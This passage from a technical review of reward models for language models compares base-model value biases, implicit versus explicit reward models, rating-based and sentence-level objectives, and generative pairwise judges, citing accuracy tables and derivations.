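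Christian and colleagues again used ten leading models based on Gemma and Llama. They scored words from the dictionary as answers to 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

When the prompt was a request for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the request was for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

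On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral values, gave less consistent results. Words about care followed the same pattern as the Big Two: they ranked higher in the Gemma-based models than in the Llama-based models as the best thing, and lower as the worst thing. But words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models under both kinds of prompt. If a model scores "obedience" relatively high as both the best and the worst thing, the scores may reflect the word itself rather than the value it stands for. The results for agency and communion are more convincing because the rankings reversed between the two kinds of prompt.

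### The same difference before reward training

These reward models differ in training data and size as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues checked whether the difference already existed in the language models. They took 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary and calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B would give each as the answer. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words in Gemma, and the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference appeared both in the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions and in the versions trained only to predict text, so instruction tuning can't be its only source.

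Christian and colleagues also searched all the tokens the two models share for the largest differences. The log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, but it also gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

difference = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. If a word has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, the weighted difference is the average probability times the log ratio, or 0.35 × 1.79 = 0.63. If a junk token has probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million, the log ratio is much larger, at 13.8, but the weighted difference is only 0.000007.

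Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the "greatest thing ever" prompt, and "Love" scored second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, with model sizes up to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, but this may be because larger models put more probability on their most likely answer, which would widen the gap without any stronger difference in values.

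### How much preference training removes

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same preference pairs, settings and ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for both. They trained one Gemma and Llama pair on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, saving each model every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 9,578.

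At step 1,000, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. Further training on the preference data narrowed this gap until about step 4,000, after which it stayed roughly constant. Between step 1,000 and step 9,578, words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "families" and "compromises" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

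They may still differ because few training pairs depend on whether love is better than freedom, so training does little to change how they rank the two.

The other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap shrank with more data, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Each run went through its data twice, so runs with more data also had more training steps. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because on Skywork the gap stopped shrinking long before training ended.

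More data did not help with every base model. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after training on 106,000 pairs. On Skywork, the gap seemed to widen during training.

The gap was also large in two models with more than 630,000 training pairs, but these models came from a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original output stage for predicting words alongside the new linear layer and trained both:

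loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term keeps the internal vectors useful for writing text, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it may also preserve the base model's preferences. Their own training method may have a similar effect, since it updated small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the gap.

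The base model's influence also persists when language models are fine-tuned on preference data. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models balance honesty and kindness, for instance when a friend asks about a bad cake. They fine-tuned two base models with two preference datasets and two algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to affect the final balance more than the dataset or algorithm did. This evidence is tentative because the study compared only two options for each.

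### From single words to whole responses

A one-word answer is unlike almost any response in the training data, so the pairwise loss does little to constrain its score, as with ordinary prefixes. The score shows the reward model's default preferences but gives no evidence about how the model weighs the parts of a long answer. A preference for "freedom" might add a full point to the score of a 300-word response about choosing a career, or almost nothing if the response contains actual advice.

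This objection largely doesn't apply to two results in the follow-up study. The comparison of probabilities doesn't depend on an unusual input, because language models predict the first word of an answer whenever they write one. In the controlled training runs, both reward models had the same training and the same unusual test, so the test's strangeness alone can't explain why they differed. Together, these results are good evidence that the base model causes the difference, but they don't show how large the difference is in ordinary responses.

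Christian and colleagues point out that their 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers, using a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. But those searches appear to have used only GRM-Gemma2-2B, so they don't test whether the difference between Gemma and Llama extends to longer text. The high-scoring results were also often ungrammatical strings that no language model would normally write.

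*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of opinions, also included longer answers. It used seven reward models to score the answer options of public opinion surveys and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall match with people varied mainly by model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models differed in both training data and base model, so the study can't separate their effects.

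Accuracy on complete responses also depends on the starting model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3 to 14%. They also compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including Tülu 3, which a separate team had tuned in stages.

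| Starting model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Tülu 3, after all stages | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% |

Training on example answers before reward training raised accuracy in Safety by 20 percentage points. These examples may have taught the model when to refuse, which is a preference, but they may also have made it better at understanding instructions. Later stages of tuning lowered accuracy, especially in Reasoning.

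Freezing the language model shows more directly what it contributes. Yang and colleagues left gemma-2b-it's parameters unchanged and trained only a small network on top of its final vectors. After training on 400,000 preference pairs, the frozen model with this network ranked 63.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole model. The gap was smaller on human judgments from another dataset, MT-Bench, where the scores were 69.5% and 71.2%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise reports strong results from a linear layer on top of a frozen model that processes images and text.

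The frozen model therefore provided well over half of the full model's above-chance accuracy on both tests. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs was 63.9% with 40,000 training comparisons and didn't improve with ten times as many. This means many of the features needed to predict the annotators' choices were present before reward training began. The small network still had to learn from the labels which features to reward, so the result doesn't mean that the language model already encoded the annotators' preferences.

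## What changes when the training objective changes

Training determines how the score uses the features in a language model's vectors, and the result depends partly on how the developer computes the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, changed only that step. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit kind is an ordinary scalar reward model. The implicit kind computes its score from the probability that the language model gives to the response:

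r_implicit(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the language model during training, π_ref is a copy from before training, and β is a constant. DPO trains a language model with this score, so any DPO model can also rank responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit score is a sum with one term per token. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models rank new responses less accurately, and Razin and colleagues wanted to know why.

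### How an update can miss a paraphrase

Their derivation freezes the transformer, so that only the output layer learns. One training step on a pair then changes the explicit model's score for some other response by approximately:

change = η × g × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

η is the step size, g is the prediction error on the training pair, and h_new is the other response's final vector. The words of that response matter only through h_new. If the language model gives "Yes" and "Sure" similar vectors, training on "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

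The implicit model's output layer has a separate weight vector u for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying u by the current vector gives the token's logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. For two one-word responses to the same prompt, the softmax's normalizing term cancels:

score gap = β(u_chosen − u_rejected) · h_x + constant

where h_x is the final vector of the prompt. The loss on this pair therefore changes only two weight vectors, those of the chosen and the rejected word. The logit of "Sure" stays the same, but its probability can change because all the probabilities must add up to one.

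Suppose β is 1, "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training pair, and an update raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1.

| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.73 | +0.60 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

The model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", but "Sure" and "Nope" have fallen by the same amount, so the gap between them is still zero.

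In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training pair. A token that matches one in the chosen response raises the new response's score if the vectors for the text before each token are similar. A different token can lower the score, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so an update can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response.

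Theorem 2 of the paper formalizes the one-word case. It assumes fixed vectors, training responses of one token, a small enough step size, and training pairs that both models can rank perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never occurred in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% because it scores the two tokens equally. The explicit model eventually correctly ranks every unseen pair that the maximum-margin solution for the training vectors correctly ranks. This helps only if the language model's vectors separate good from bad responses in the same direction for new words as for the training words.

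### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The researchers trained all of the models' parameters in these experiments. In the simplest one, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, then tested explicit and implicit reward models on paraphrases of those responses. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time.

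This test measures what the score depends on, because the wording changes while the meaning stays the same. The theorem predicts ties, but a result of 2% means that the implicit models reversed their preference. The longer responses or the changes to the transformer must be responsible, since the theorem covers neither. The test also combined many prompts with only a few responses, so it provides little evidence of how often reversals would happen with more varied text.

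Razin and colleagues then trained six language models of one to eight billion parameters on two real datasets. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
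| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH results fit the explanation well. Both kinds of model learned the training task, but only the explicit models could apply what they learned to other mathematics problems. The UltraFeedback results fit less well. The implicit models scored lower even before the responses were reworded, and rewording lowered their scores by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses in wording. This is plausible, but the comparison with paraphrases doesn't confirm it.

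They also do not explain why the implicit models scored ten points higher on mathematics and code after training on chat. A model can rank many of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly by recognizing human style, so neither this lead nor the explicit models' 98.8% necessarily means better error detection.

The experiments weaken some rival explanations, including the idea that an implicit model has a harder task because raising a correct response's score means making the model more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can score every correct solution higher than every incorrect one by a margin of β while making correct solutions at most 2.7 times as likely as before. A probability of one in a billion, for example, need not rise above three in a billion. In a test on finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, implicit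 models recognized valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but never generated one.

The implicit score uses vectors from the middle of the response, where the text is incomplete, but this is probably not the main reason it does worse than explicit models. Explicit models kept their advantage even when they were trained on the vectors of all tokens.

### Ratings instead of pairs

Annotators can also rate each response separately on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A reward model then learns to predict the ratings, usually by minimizing the squared error. This loss determines the absolute scores for each prompt, whereas the pairwise loss determines only the differences between them.

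Pairs and ratings usually come from different datasets, which makes the two objectives hard to compare. *HelpSteer2-Preference* addressed this in 2024 by collecting pairwise preferences for responses that already had ratings, and its best model combined both objectives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both at once. Their model, SMORM, has one transformer with two output layers. One layer gives a single score and learns from pairs, and the other predicts the ratings:

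loss = Bradley-Terry loss on pairs + squared error on ratings

Both losses change the same transformer, so the ratings can affect the pairwise score by changing the vector from which the model computes it.

To connect the objectives, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in a predicted preference by the error in the scores. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so an error in the score gap changes the preference probability by at most a quarter as much. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the typical error in the gap is √(2 × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of a single score. This gives:

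average error in the preference probability ≤ ¼ √(2 × MSE)

If the errors in two responses' scores are uncorrelated, an MSE of 0.16 guarantees that the predicted preference probability is off by at most 0.14 on average. Without that condition, one score could be 0.4 too high and the other 0.4 too low, so the gap would be off by 0.8 and the probability could be off by almost 0.2. A high MSE doesn't imply wrong preferences, because adding 50 to all scores for one prompt makes the MSE enormous without changing any preference.

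A second result relates the two output layers. If pairwise scores and ratings are positively correlated, a response's average predicted rating is at least c times its pairwise score, minus a constant ε. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why the pairwise score alone does about as well as an average of both outputs. But the result only sets a minimum, so a response with a higher pairwise score can still have a lower rating. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a pairwise score of 4 guarantees a rating of at least 1, and a score of 2 guarantees a rating of at least 0.

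The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for models based on gemma-2b-it.

| Training and score | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Ratings only, average rating | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Both, pairwise score | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Both, average rating | 63.6% | 65.4% |

Joint training helped both outputs, but the pairs came from Unified-Feedback, so the joint models were trained on more responses as well as a second kind of label. The poor results for ratings alone also don't show that ratings are worse labels. The score is a plain average over attributes, which can weight verbosity as much as helpfulness, and the same method reached 76.3% and 66.0% with a 7B Mistral model.

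Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment to test what happens under optimization pressure. They took the pairs from Skywork and kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the Skywork data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. The prompts for optimization came from Unified-Feedback, a different distribution. A larger reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the "gold" score, which stands in for true quality.

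SMORM's gold score kept rising in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, and it also rose with proximal policy optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score for a model trained with Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss fell as n grew, although the reward model's own score rose. With proximal policy optimization, the gold score fell for ODIN, a method that separates length from quality. Averaging the scores of separately trained pairwise and ratings models was not enough to do well in both settings. The average did well with proximal policy optimization but did worse than the pairwise model alone in best-of-n sampling.

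This is good evidence that joint training makes the score harder to exploit, at least as measured by another reward model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learns finer differences in quality from ratings, but they measured accuracy and gold scores, not which features the model uses. The curves would look the same whether the model had learned to rely less on format or to detect errors.

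Changing the loss without adding labels has a smaller effect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model, OPRM, to rate each response from 1 to 9 using only pairwise labels. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the nine digits. Suppose the chosen response gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the rejected one gets a 6 or a 3 with equal probability. An 8 is always the higher rating and a 5 is higher half the time, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

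Training an identical 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On a role-playing benchmark, a smaller Qwen model averaged 64.3% with OPRM and 63.5% with the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss removed nearly all of that difference, raising the average to 64.2%. These comparisons again measure only accuracy.

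### One preference from many sentence scores

Pairwise labels on whole responses can also train a model that scores each sentence. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. A separate program divides the response into sentences and marks the end of each. At each mark, the reward model scores all the text so far. A sentence's own score is the score at its end minus the score at the end of the previous sentence.

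The model then adds up the sentence scores, each multiplied by a learned weight:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the score after sentence i, and s₀ is the score of the prompt alone. An attention mechanism computes the weights by comparing a vector for the whole response with a vector for the text up to each sentence. The Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the total.

Suppose the score is 0.2 after the prompt and then 1.0, 1.6 and 0.9 after each of three sentences. Each sentence's score is the change it produces, so the sentence scores are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7. If every weight were 1, the intermediate scores would cancel and the total would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The prompt's score is the same for both responses, so it wouldn't affect the comparison, and this would be an ordinary scalar reward model. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 0.57, and the bad last sentence lowers it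 by only 0.07.

The model can use the weights to make some sentences count more than others, but the labels don't determine which ones. If two sentences have equal weights, scores of 1 and 0 give the same total as scores of 0 and 1. Training on prefixes would constrain the intermediate scores more directly.

Qiu and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary scalar model from Llama 3.1 8B on the same UltraFeedback pairs with the same settings. The sentence-level model was 2.7 points more accurate on RewardBench, with its largest advantage in Reasoning. Both the differences and the weights seem to matter. On AlpacaEval, a version that averaged the raw scores at the sentence ends had a win rate of 40.1% against the full method, compared with 44.0% for the ordinary model.

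There is much less evidence that the new objective changes which parts of a response affect its score. The only evidence is a color-coded example in which a student asks whether to drop out of college. The response contains two useful suggestions, followed by a complaint that school is dull. The sentence-level model scored the suggestions high and the complaint low. The ordinary model produces only one score for the whole response, so its display uses a single color and can't show how much each sentence contributed. Deleting the complaint and scoring the response again with both models would show whether the complaint affects their scores differently.

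Sentence scores may still be useful for reinforcement learning. A language model trained with them beat one trained with the ordinary reward model in 58.5% of comparisons, or 51.4% after adjusting for length. The sentence-level method also won 76.5% of comparisons against a version that computed sentence scores from the ordinary model's prefix scores. That version's poor result fits the theory that the ordinary loss leaves prefix scores undetermined.

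### Reading both responses together

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares scalar reward models with a generative one that reads an instruction, the prompt and both responses in one sequence, then outputs "A" or "B" without writing any reasoning first.

The objective changes less than the name "generative" suggests. Like any token's logit, those of "A" and "B" are linear functions of the last token's vector. If the model gives nearly all its probability to these two letters, the loss for a pair in which A is better is:

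−log P(A) = −log σ((u_A − u_B) · h_last)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a single number in place of the score gap. The main change is that h_last now comes from a sequence containing both responses. Tokens in the second response can attend to the first, so the network can compare 42 with 45 directly. The output weights also come from the pretrained language model, while a scalar model's linear layer is new.

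The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. GRAM adds two steps to the generative baseline. It first learns to write both responses to each prompt, without using the preference labels, then trains on the labels with label smoothing. The table also includes HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
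|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative baseline | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative baseline | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

The scalar models did better on pairs from the training dataset, while the generative baselines did better on other data. This could be because the scalar models learned more cues specific to Unified-Feedback, but accuracy alone can't identify those cues. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer and more varied input makes the generative task harder and so discourages overfitting, but they don't test this separately from the benefit of comparing responses directly.

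Comparing GRAM with the scalar model reveals less about joint reading, because the scalar model had no first stage. With the larger base model, about half of GRAM's 11-point lead on RewardBench comes from the extra steps. Label smoothing alone added only 0.7 points to the generative baseline, so most of that half probably depends on learning to write the responses. Adding a text-generation loss to the scalar model raised its RewardBench accuracy to 77.4% with the larger base model but lowered it to 71.2% with the smaller one.

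Joint reading is also less practical for best-of-n sampling, which needs one score per response. GRAM therefore compares each candidate with a reference response and averages the result over both orders of the pair. As the number of candidates per prompt rose to 244, the responses GRAM chose kept their quality, as scored by a separate reward model, while those the baselines chose got worse beyond about 50 candidates. Interaction distillation is one attempt to avoid the extra comparisons.

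### Joint reading and written reasoning

Adding written reasoning is a separate change, because a model can write a critique of a single response before scoring it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes results for three 27-billion-parameter models that differ in these respects. PPE has one test based on preferences and one based on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Reads | Writes a critique | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
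|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | One response | No | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | Both responses | No | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| CLoud-Gemma-2 | One response | Yes | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% |

Joint reading was associated with a gain of 5.4 points on RewardBench, close to the 5.9-point gain for GRAM's larger generative baseline. On the other three tests, scores barely changed or fell slightly. The critique was associated with a gain of 5.5 points on RMB and a loss of 4.3 points on correctness, where one would expect reasoning to help most. The three averages are between 68.6% and 69.0%. These results come from DeepSeek's reproductions of existing methods, and differences in training could explain some of the gaps, but the results cast doubt on a general advantage for either change. GRAM's lead outside its training data may partly reflect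 the choice of RewardBench as the main test.

Newer generative reward models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so an older critique model may not show all that reasoning can do. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative model that scores one response at a time. The model samples several evaluations of the chosen response and several of the rejected one, and the training signal comes from comparing the two groups. The model still writes evaluations, but training avoids the extra computation of comparing responses in pairs during reinforcement learning.

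Huang and colleagues' comparison of joint and separate scoring is inconclusive because tied scores explain part of the difference. A cleaner experiment would train four models from the same base on the same pairs, with one or both responses as input and with or without written reasoning. Inserting the same error at different positions in a response would then show whether either change affects which parts of the response influence the model's judgment.
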